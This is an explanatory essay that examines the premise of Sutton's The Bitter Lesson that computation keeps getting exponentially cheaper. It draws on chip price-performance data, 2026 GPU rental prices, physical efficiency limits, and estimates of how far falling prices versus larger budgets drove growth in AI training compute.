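# The Bitter Lesson's premise that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper

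## What the essay claims about the cost of computation

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argues from seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research that general methods which use ever more computation end up beating methods built on researchers' own expertise, "and by a large margin". Sutton, for many years a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that keeps learning on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain.

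Sutton attributes the success of general methods to a cause outside AI research: Moore's law, "or rather its generalization of continued exponentially falling cost per unit of ...". He writes that most researchers work as though the computation available to them were constant, but that over a slightly longer time than a typical research project, "massively more computation inevitably ...". He writes almost nothing else about cost, and the rest of the essay is about methods.

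### Units, prices and exponential decline

The cost per unit of computation is what a buyer pays for a fixed amount of computer arithmetic. In AI the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (such as an addition) on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is the number of FLOPs it can do each second, written FLOP/s. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, usually adjusted for inflation, so it rises as the cost per unit falls.

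Most of the arithmetic in modern AI runs on AI chips, processors that companies build or adapt for AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Many users rent these chips instead of owning them, and the rental price is what they pay per hour for each chip. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

For illustration, suppose a chip does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour. An hour's rent buys 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a dollar buys 1.8 × 10¹⁸. A model that needs 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute would then cost $2 million to train, if the chips never idle.

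"Exponentially" means that the cost shrinks by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time. If it halves every two years, the cost after t years is 2^(−t/2) of what it was at the start. After ten years it has halved five times, a 32-fold fall. A training run that cost $2 million at the start would then cost $62,500, or the same $2 million would buy 32 times as many operations. The time a steadily growing quantity takes to double is called its doubling time, and in this example the doubling time of price-performance is two years.

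### Moore's law and its generalization

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, doubles about every two years. It is a narrower claim than Sutton's because it doesn't cover price. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) gives the law in this form, notes that it doesn't cover the speed of computation either, and adds that FLOP/s per dollar has grown at roughly the same exponential rate.

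The price of computation fell as transistor counts rose because manufacturers could sell a chip with twice the transistors for about what the old one had cost, and for decades each transistor also ran faster than its predecessor. The extra speed depended on Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, which let designers raise a chip's speed without overheating it. That rule broke down around 2006.

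Sutton's generalization of Moore's law keeps only the falling price of computation and leaves out the number of transistors on a chip. It can therefore cover all seventy years of AI research, which began before the integrated circuit was invented. It also means that one trend can fail while the other holds. If transistors stop getting cheaper to make, putting twice as many on a chip doesn't lower the price of arithmetic. Engineers can also lower that price without adding transistors, by designing chips for the particular arithmetic that AI needs. In undated notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, lists such dedicated hardware among his reasons to expect further gains while Moore's law declines.

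### The argument in four steps

Set out premise by premise, the essay's reasoning runs like this:

1. The cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially.
2. So the computation available to researchers grows greatly within little more than the length of one research project.
3. General methods keep improving as computation grows. The essay names two, search (working through many possible moves or solutions) and learning (improving from data or experience).
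4. Knowledge that researchers build in by hand helps early on, then reaches a plateau and even holds back further progress.

Given enough time, therefore, the general methods win.

Step 4 is history, which Sutton gives as a numbered list of "historical observations" about how AI researchers have behaved and what became of their systems. Step 3 is mostly history too. Sutton writes that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily", which is a fair description of the past but also a guess about amounts of computation that nobody has tried yet. The main forecast is in steps 1 and 2. The falling cost of computation was already documented in 2019, and Sutton projects it forward with the word "continued". In step 2, he treats that projection as something that "inevitably" happens.

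The essay's cases from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision support steps 3 and 4. The essay presents step 1, the falling cost of computation, as the "ultimate reason" for everything else, but gives no price series or source for it and doesn't include it among the numbered observations. A reader could therefore accept every case in the essay and still doubt that computation will keep getting cheaper.

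That doubt would matter, because the essay's conclusion depends on growth in computation. Sutton concedes that if the available computation were constant, human knowledge "would be one of the only ways to improve performance", so a researcher who expects no more computation is right to build in expertise. Timing matters too, because a general method can lose to a specialized one until the hardware is fast enough. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the approach behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly in 1997 to Deep Blue, IBM's purpose-built chess machine, which used thousands of hand-designed features.

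Step 3 holds only if nothing else runs out first. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an instance of the lesson. Sutton said that they are a way of using massive computation, but that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge and scale only "up to the limits of the Internet". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. On this view, cheap computation favours methods that can keep using more of it, and a method that uses a lot today may not be able to.

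### A strict reading and a loose one

The premise about computation can mean strictly that each unit gets cheaper, or loosely that more computation becomes available for whatever reason. Step 1 is the strict claim, but step 2 and everything after it require only the loose one. A learning algorithm that uses ten times as many operations in training gains the same amount whether each operation costs a tenth as much or somebody spends ten times as much.

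A simple identity makes the point exact. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* defines the stock of available computation as price-performance multiplied by the money that goes into computing in a year; a further factor, the share of computing that goes to AI, gives the amount for AI development:

computation for AI = (FLOP/s per dollar) × (dollars spent on computing) × (AI's share)

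Because the factors multiply, their doublings add. If price-performance doubles, spending quadruples and AI's share stays the same, the total grows eightfold, which is three doublings, one from price-performance and two from spending.

The identity also shows that steps 1 and 2 can each hold without the other. If prices stay constant while spending doubles every year, step 2 holds for as long as that spending can continue. If prices and budgets both halve, step 1 holds but the amount of computation people can buy doesn't grow. Falling cost is enough for step 2 only when budgets at least hold steady. The essay seems to assume steady budgets, as with a research group that has about the same funds for each project and finds each new machine faster than the last.

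When Nielsen wrote, few organisations would pay more than a few thousand dollars to train a network, but he expected that many would one day pay millions. He remarked that this increase in spending "isn't strictly relevant" to an argument about unit cost but would help the essay's conclusion in practice. Joy Buchanan, writing for the economics site Econlib in February 2026, gives spending a larger role. She argues that the essay is about the scalability of methods, but that scalability becomes apparent only once investment has loosened the limits on computation. She suggests that people who underestimated the pace of AI may have misjudged how much money would be invested.

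On the loose reading, step 2 can still hold if prices stop falling, but the word "inevitably" becomes harder to justify. When computation gets cheaper, every buyer benefits without anyone in AI having to decide anything, whereas someone has to choose higher spending year after year, and the extra computation goes to whoever pays. A university laboratory on a fixed grant gains nothing from a large company's purchases unless prices fall too.

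Lower prices can themselves increase spending on computation. The blog post *Edmonton is a world leader in the science of artificial intelligence* describes an undated talk in Edmonton in which Sutton credited the "relentless decrease in the price of computing" with making AI practical, since deep learning algorithms had hardly changed since the 1980s. He added that people use more computation as it gets cheaper. If the price halves and buyers respond by using four times as much, their total spending doubles. Falling prices may therefore account for some of the growth in spending.

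### The missing rate, end date and unit

The essay gives no rate for the fall in cost. An earlier set of slides does. Sutton, in *Creating Human-level AI*, an undated talk with a chart of computer Go that runs to 2014, stated that computer power per $1,000 doubles every 18 months, over a graph that the roboticist Hans Moravec drew in 1998. How fast the doubling goes makes a great difference to what a fixed budget can buy:

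| Cost halves every | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10 times as much | 102 times | about 10,300 times |
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 3 years | 3.2 times | 10 times | 102 times |

If "slightly longer" than a research project means five years, a group with a flat budget ends up with ten times the computation at the rate on the slides, which can fairly be called "massively more". If the cost of computation halves every three years instead, the group gets about three times as much, and clever hand-built expertise might well match that gain. At the slower rate, the argument holds only if researchers are willing to look further ahead than step 2 requires.

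The essay also gives no end date. Nielsen objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and so gives no guidance to someone who must choose a method now. He guesses that computational power per unit cost may still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. A factor of a million is about twenty doublings, which would take thirty years at one doubling every 18 months, or forty at one every two years.

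The essay also doesn't specify a unit for the cost of computation. The slides use computer power per $1,000 of machine, but one could also use operations per dollar of rent, or include the price of electricity. The type of operation matters too, because a chip does less work to operate on short, imprecise numbers than on long, exact ones. The cost of computation may fall at different rates depending on which measure is used.

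### What Sutton has said since 2019

Sutton has continued to affirm the premise, sometimes as a claim about price and sometimes as one about quantity. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, a research programme for the following five to ten years, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) wrote that "Moore's law and its generalizations bring steady exponential increases in computer power", a sentence that doesn't mention price. They also added a qualification that the essay lacks, that computer power is "never infinite" and that using it efficiently matters more as it grows, because computation then determines more of an agent's performance.

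Sutton brought up price again in a talk in the summer of the same year. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022) reports that he put the chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four, and expected the odds to climb each year after that. His stated reason was that computing power gets cheaper every year, which is the strict reading of the premise. The 2030 figure is the same one that appears on his older slides.

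In the 2025 interview, Patel described computation as "growing exponentially", and Sutton agreed in one word. He was less committed to the lesson as a whole. When Patel asked whether it would still apply once AI systems could do AI research, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", which need not hold for the next 70 years. They were discussing AI researchers, not chip prices, so this is hardly a retraction of the premise about cost. But it fits poorly with the essay's word "inevitably", and is more modest than the claim many readers have taken from the essay.

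Sutton returned to computing power on 19 July 2026, in an interview that 金 (2026) published in Chinese for the business news outlet Yicai as *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*. He said that computing power had grown exponentially for decades, doubling every 18 months, and had reshaped every industry. His slides from before the essay gave the same rate, and he offered no recent measurement to support it. It is also impossible to tell from the translation whether he meant computing power per dollar or in total.

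In that interview, he said that today's large models use energy and computation inefficiently, partly because conventional computers keep moving data back and forth between memory and processor. Parallel hardware that leaves the data in place could save a great deal of power. His long-term goal is a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) that learns and plans in real time on about 20 watts. Such hardware would use less energy per operation, which is one way the cost per unit of computation could keep falling, but it has not been invented yet.

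## Is a unit of computation still getting cheaper?

A week after Sutton published his essay in March 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave six objections to it in *A Better Lesson*, the fifth of which was about hardware. Moore's law was slowing, he wrote, and some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. With Dennard scaling over, machines also drew more power as they got faster. The computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Brooks concluded that Sutton's advice would make AI impractical.

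### Smaller transistors, smaller savings

Manufacturers print chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon, so the cost of a transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. Features are now so small that printing them takes more steps and far more expensive machines, which raises the price of a wafer. Some circuits, especially on-chip memory, have also nearly stopped shrinking. If a new process fits 60% more transistors on a wafer that costs 60% more, Moore's law continues slowly, but a transistor costs the same as before. It is hard to tell how close the industry is to that point, because manufacturers don't publish their costs and outside estimates disagree. Some estimates show the cost per transistor staying flat since about 2012, while others show it still falling slightly.

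Dennard scaling failed for a different reason. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (roughly, the charge needed to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. When every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, C and V also fall to 0.7 of their former values, while f can rise by a factor of 1/0.7. Power then falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7), or about half. The transistor also takes up half the area, so a square millimetre of chip gets no hotter, although it holds twice as many transistors and each runs faster.

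In the mid-2000s, designers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With voltage fixed, the power each transistor uses (proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency) changes by a factor of 0.7 × 1 × (1/0.7) = 1. Each transistor uses as much power as before in half the space, so the chip overheats unless designers limit its speed or leave parts of it idle.

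Brooks was therefore right about both trends, though his twenty-year figure probably describes a general-purpose processor running one program at a time, which is not how AI uses chips. The price of arithmetic also depends on how many operations designers can get out of each transistor, and they had a lot of room to increase that number.

### How arithmetic got cheaper anyway

A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy and area on fetching instructions and working out what to do next. AI chips have units that multiply whole blocks of numbers on a single instruction, so more of the silicon does arithmetic. Using shorter numbers also saves area. The circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so an 8-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth of the area of a 32-bit one, and neural networks tolerate the lost precision well. The third source of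 gains is packaging. Manufacturers now mount several pieces of silicon side by side with stacks of memory next to them, so data travels only millimetres and the arithmetic units spend less time idle.

Brooks anticipated this reply in his sixth objection. He argued that special-purpose chips lock the hardware to one network structure, so each new problem needs a new chip, and that designing these chips takes the kind of human ingenuity Sutton wanted to do without. The chips have turned out less restrictive than he feared, because GPUs and TPUs specialise in multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which nearly every kind of neural network does. His point about ingenuity holds, but it doesn't affect the price of computation.

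A more serious worry is that some of these gains can't go on for long. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves their size three times, and they can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, collected prices and speeds for 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. It found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). Computation kept getting cheaper throughout this period, even though Dennard scaling had already ended, but much more slowly than on Sutton's slides. Over fifteen years, doubling every 2.46 years multiplies what a dollar buys by nearly 70, compared with 1,024 for doubling every 18 months.

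The rate varied with the choice of chips. Price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for 26 GPU models common in machine learning research, and every 2.95 years for the best chips available in each month. Epoch suspected that the faster figure partly reflected laboratories buying better GPUs over time, and settled on a doubling time of about two and a half years.

Epoch AI used a different method for its 2026 estimate. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold and divided the total by what buyers had spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The estimate covers 24 types of chip, and those that sold more count for more. Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same.

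On this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It therefore doubled every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3), which is compatible with Sutton's 18 months. Without adjusting for inflation, growth was 45% a year.

Growth was uneven over those three years, however. Price-performance rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, to its successors, the Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The fitted rate of 49% a year is based on twelve quarters and a single large change of generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold gain, or about 40% a year.

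It is tempting to put Epoch's two results side by side and conclude that the fall in price has sped up, from 2.46 years per doubling to 1.7. They don't support that, because they measure different things:

| | Older study | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2006 to 2021 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Chips | 470 GPU models, including many not used for AI | 24 AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's |
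| Weighting | every model counts once | by spending |
| Performance | 32-bit operations per second | operations per second × bits per number |

The choice of 32-bit speed matters most, because designers of AI chips have given most of the new silicon to shorter number formats. A study of 32-bit arithmetic therefore leaves out most of what AI developers were paying for. The 2026 method counts a chip's speed in short formats, but not the saving a developer makes by switching from longer formats to shorter ones. For developers who can switch, the price has fallen faster than 49% a year.

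Comparing two Nvidia chips applies the newer measure to a longer period. In 2025 dollars, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, which is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but this rate matches the one from 2023 to 2025, which suggests that the earlier result was not just a product of the years chosen.

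Comparing the same two chips helps settle Brooks's point about power. Nvidia rates the P100 at 300 watts and the GB300 at about 1,400. The newer chip draws far more power, as he said it would, but uses about a fortieth of the energy for each unit of work.

All of these figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and Epoch warns that real performance also depends on memory, networking and software. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 reads its memory about 11 times as fast as the P100, so memory speed per dollar has only doubled in nine years. A task limited mainly by memory speed, as running a large language model often is, has therefore gained much less than 37-fold.

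### Rents rose in 2026

For those who rent chips instead of buying them, however, computation became more expensive. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip industry and also helps to arrange rentals, surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers every month. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40%. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so a dollar bought about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations at the October price and 1.5 × 10¹⁸ at the March price.

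Demand was the main cause. SemiAnalysis points to coding agents, image and video generation, and the spread of models that anyone can download and run. Supply then tightened too. Contract prices for the two kinds of memory chip used in servers were on course to reach about four and five times their levels of a year earlier. Server makers, worried about their margins, raised prices by more than their component costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations. SemiAnalysis found that by March it was becoming impossible to rent recent Nvidia chips for any length of time.

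The shortage had reversed only part of a long decline in prices by April 2026. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 in early 2023 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. Many people in the industry had expected prices to keep falling. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who runs a company that tracks chip prices, recalled the belief in 2025 that the price of computing would "keep going down forever". She then said prices had risen 15% to 20% so far in 2026, for both old and new chips.

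Prices jumped again in the autumn. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the H100 index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing time, had reached $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month. Companies that couldn't get newer chips were turning to the four-year-old H100. H100 prices vary a lot depending on how they are measured, though. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that a mid-October index of completed rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

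GPU rents began to fall in November. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives Ornn's figures for three newer Nvidia chips. The table shows them beside the September prices that 정 reported. The peak prices are calculated from the percentage falls.

| Chip | 7 September | Autumn peak | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | about $7.80 | $6.53 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $6.75 | about $9.90 | $9.07 |
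| B300 (Blackwell) | not reported | about $14.30 | $10.87 |

SpaceX, which rents out AI chips on a large scale, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. It was also offering about 50,000 H200s, which the AI company Anthropic had decided not to keep, at about $5 an hour for delivery in early 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

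Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputed part of this picture. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) quotes him as saying that installations of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters cost more. Musk has chips to rent out, so he is not a neutral source, but prices can fall for small installations and rise for some clusters at the same time. Even after the falls, a B200 cost about a third more to rent in late November than in early September, so it is too early to say that rents have resumed their decline.

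### Three prices for the same chip

Price-performance can improve while rents rise because the two involve different prices. A chip's production cost covers silicon, memory, packaging and testing. Its sale price adds the designer's margin, which is large at Nvidia. The rent has to cover the chip, the rest of the server, the building, electricity and borrowing, but in a shortage it rises to whatever the highest bidder will pay.

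Epoch's estimate mixes the first two. It uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, because Google and Amazon kept their chips for their own data centres during the period. That is a large part of why Google's TPU v6e appears to give 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. An outside customer would not have got that price. The estimate also excludes the server around the chip and stops at the end of 2025, so it leaves out most of the jump in memory and server prices.

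If a new chip costs twice as much as the old one and does four times the work, price-performance has doubled. If anyone could buy the new chip immediately, nobody would pay more than a quarter of the new chip's rent for the old one, and old rents would drop. But when the new chips are sold out months ahead, customers bid for the old ones, and the owners of both collect more rent than they would if new chips were readily available.

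In 2026, most of the improvement from the H100 to the B200 went to the companies that owned the chips. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. At Ornn's September rents, a renter who switched to the B200 got only about 12% more work per dollar. At Epoch's 2025 purchase prices, a buyer got about 75% more work per dollar from the closely related GB200 than from an H100.

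Over three years, H100 rents also fell less than Epoch's figure of 45% a year in ordinary dollars implies. At the implied rate, a contract that cost around $3 in early 2023 would have cost about $1 in the spring of 2026, but it cost about $2.40. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a better chip doesn't make a building or a loan cheaper, but much of it is due to scarcity. Sutton's premise therefore fits purchase prices from 2023 to 2025 well, but it fits 2026 rents badly.

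### How much room physics leaves

Shortages end, but the energy that an operation takes also has a physical minimum. Erasing one bit at room temperature uses at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, known as Landauer's limit. Ordinary chips can't get near it, because a transistor needs many times that energy to switch reliably, and charging the wires between transistors takes more still. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the minimum losses from switching, wiring and leakage for the kind of transistor that nearly all chips use. They estimated that such chips could become roughly 200 times more efficient than they were in 2023, which is between seven and eight doublings. The estimate depends on guesses about future wires and transistors, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

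Electricity makes up so little of the cost of computation that a limit on chips' energy efficiency does not yet limit the price. An H100 draws 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 3% of an hourly rent of $2.35. Cooling and the rest of the server might double that. Prices could therefore fall a long way through cheaper manufacturing, thinner margins and an end to the shortage, even if chips never became more efficient.

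Together, the two figures put a rough ceiling on how much cheaper computation can get. If everything except the chip's own electricity became free, computation would cost about a thirtieth of what it does now. A 200-fold gain in efficiency would then make it about 6,000 times cheaper in total. That is between twelve and thirteen doublings, or a little over twenty years at Epoch's recent rate. The million-fold gain that Nielsen guesses for the next few decades would require a different kind of hardware or much cheaper electricity.

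## How much of AI's growth in computation came from lower prices

AI's use of computation has grown much faster than prices have fallen, so the rest of the growth must have come from higher spending. The amount of extra spending differs between the board games in Sutton's essay and later language models.

### Chess and Go

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of how well chess and Go programs played and how much computation they used. The chess records run from a 1957 program on an IBM mainframe to a 2019 tournament entrant, while the computing data for Go start in 1990. They measured playing strength in Elo, the standard rating scale for players. A chess player rated 242 Elo above an opponent should score about 80% of the available points in a long match.

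A tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Differences in computation explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% of the variation in Go ratings.

In chess, falling prices were enough to cover the long-run growth in computation. Thompson and colleagues estimated from the actual cost of chess systems that computation per dollar grew by about 48% a year, while the computation that programs used grew by 38%. On average, programmers used more computation while spending less. The same was true in Go, where computation per dollar grew by an estimated 117% a year and use by 95%.

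The famous victories don't fit these averages, because they came when spending peaked. The cost of chess systems rose until Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and then fell. The cost of Go systems peaked in 2008, when the creators of the program MoGo ran it on supercomputers, and again in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. By a rough count in the same study, AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, because chips had become about 100 times better and AlphaGo used about 75 times as many processors.

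Measured in doublings, those two factors are nearly equal, so about half of the increase came from using more hardware. At the improvement rates estimated for Go and chess, a 75-fold gain from lower prices alone would have taken six to eleven years. The falling prices Sutton describes would probably have led to a winning Go program eventually, but DeepMind had the budget to build one in 2016.

### What the correlation leaves open

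Computation, playing strength and the quality of algorithms all rose over the same decades. A regression of strength on computation attributes to computation the effects of anything else that improved at the same time, so the 88% is not the share of progress in chess that computation caused. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power. In Go, a new search algorithm greatly improved play in 2006.

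They respond that engineers in these fields run experiments. The US weather agency, for example, can test how much a computer twice as fast would help by letting a forecast that normally takes one hour to compute run for two. They also argue that nobody would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on bigger machines without good evidence that the machines help.

This is convincing evidence that computation improves results, but it doesn't show how much of the historical gain came from computation. A better guide for chess is the Deep Blue team's planning estimate that each tenfold increase in speed adds about 200 Elo points. Computation for chess grew tenfold about every seven years, which at that rate would add 28 points a year. Programs actually gained about 38 points a year, so on that estimate computation accounts for roughly three quarters of the progress.

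### Why steady gains get expensive

Each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of Elo points, so steady progress needs exponential growth in computation. Thompson and colleagues found a similar relationship in weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, though they had only five data points for protein folding and data from only one company, BP, for oil. In weather forecasting, ten times the computation reduced the temperature error by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

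Suppose a chess system costs $10,000 and its owner wants to add 726 points, which takes three tenfold increases in computation. If prices don't fall, the new system costs $10 million. If the price of computation halves every two years, the owner can wait about twenty years and get the same gain for $10,000. Thompson and colleagues therefore expect progress in many fields to slow if computation stops getting cheaper, because the cost of each equal gain would rise exponentially.

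The argument assumes that the value of a step doesn't grow with its cost. That is reasonable for chess, where people lost interest in expensive machines once one had beaten Kasparov. It is less obviously reasonable for AI systems that companies can sell, and AI developers have since kept multiplying their budgets for years.

### Training runs since 2018

A large model's training compute is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the run, adjusted for idle time. Epoch AI found that for the models that used the most computation, speed per chip had grown by a factor of 1.41 a year since 2018, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53.

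Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth come from their logarithms. The share for the number of chips, for example, is

ln 1.69 / (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) ≈ 41%.

Training time contributed about 33% and speed per chip about 27%. The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, less than the measured growth in training compute of 4.2 times a year, because each series is missing data for different models. Chips also spent slightly less time idle over the years, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models and left this out.

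The 27% measures the contribution of faster chips, which is different from the contribution of lower prices. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, speed per chip doubles but a dollar buys no more computation. If a chip's price halves and its speed stays the same, a developer can buy two for the old price, and the gain is counted as growth in the number of chips.

The price of whole training runs is a more direct measure. Epoch AI estimated these costs by charging each run for its share of the hardware's life, plus energy. Three of its estimates, in 2023 dollars, show how price and spending combined:

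| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold. Spending grew 250-fold and computation per dollar about 6.5-fold, so lower prices accounted for roughly a quarter of the doublings and bigger budgets for the rest. At GPT-3's price per operation, Grok 4 would have cost more than $3 billion. If OpenAI had kept its budget at $2 million, it could have bought about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, slightly less than it used for GPT-3.5 in 2022.

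Three models are a small sample, but the broader trends give similar results. If price-performance improved at the rates Epoch measured for chips, lower prices account for between 20% and 28% of the growth in training compute. The share is higher when calculated from Epoch's figure for the growth in training costs, 2.4 times a year. Dividing the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute by 2.4 implies that computation per dollar grew about 1.7 times a year, which is 39% of the total growth measured in doublings. That is probably too high for price alone, since developers also moved to shorter number formats and kept their chips busier. The 2.4 figure is also a historical rate, from a list of models that ends with Grok 4.

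Lower prices explain more of the growth in computation for the industry as a whole than for the largest training runs, because the industry's budgets grew more slowly. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With price-performance improving 49% a year, spending would have had to grow about 70% a year, which matches the growth in the largest cloud companies' investment. On these figures, lower prices account for a little over 40% of the doublings in computing power.

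All these shares credit to bigger budgets even the spending that lower prices encouraged.

### Spending when prices rise

The rise in rents in 2026 tested whether computation would keep growing without getting cheaper per unit. Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they aren't directly comparable with the cost of a training run.

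Some of Anthropic's spending on computation went on higher prices. About half of its third-quarter computing bill was for short-term purchases, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US financial regulator in a filing that such computation "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic attributed most of its $567 million operating loss to these short-term purchases. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

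For a buyer in that position, more computation became available while its price was rising, which only the loose reading of Sutton's premise allows.

### Who can pay, and for how long

In his fourth objection to Sutton, Rodney Brooks wrote in 2019 that only very large companies could afford the computation that many networks needed, which put AI research out of reach of individuals and even large university departments. He called this "not a sustainable model" for making progress.

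He was right about who would be shut out. When he wrote, the most expensive training run on Epoch's list was AlphaGo Zero, at about $600,000. Grok 4 cost about 800 times as much. A university group with $20,000 could have paid for 1% of GPT-3's training in 2020. By 2025, prices had fallen enough that the same money would have paid for about 6% of GPT-3's training, but only 0.004% of Grok 4's. Many researchers therefore can't follow Sutton's advice at the largest scale, though this doesn't refute his claim about which methods win.

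It is harder to judge whether the spending can last. It has already lasted much longer than Brooks seemed to expect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts yearly investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's economic output. For new computation to quadruple each year while price-performance improves 49% a year, spending must grow 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's present output. Epoch concludes that this would be feasible only if AI itself greatly accelerated economic growth.

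The leading developers can increase their computation faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computation each year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the industry.

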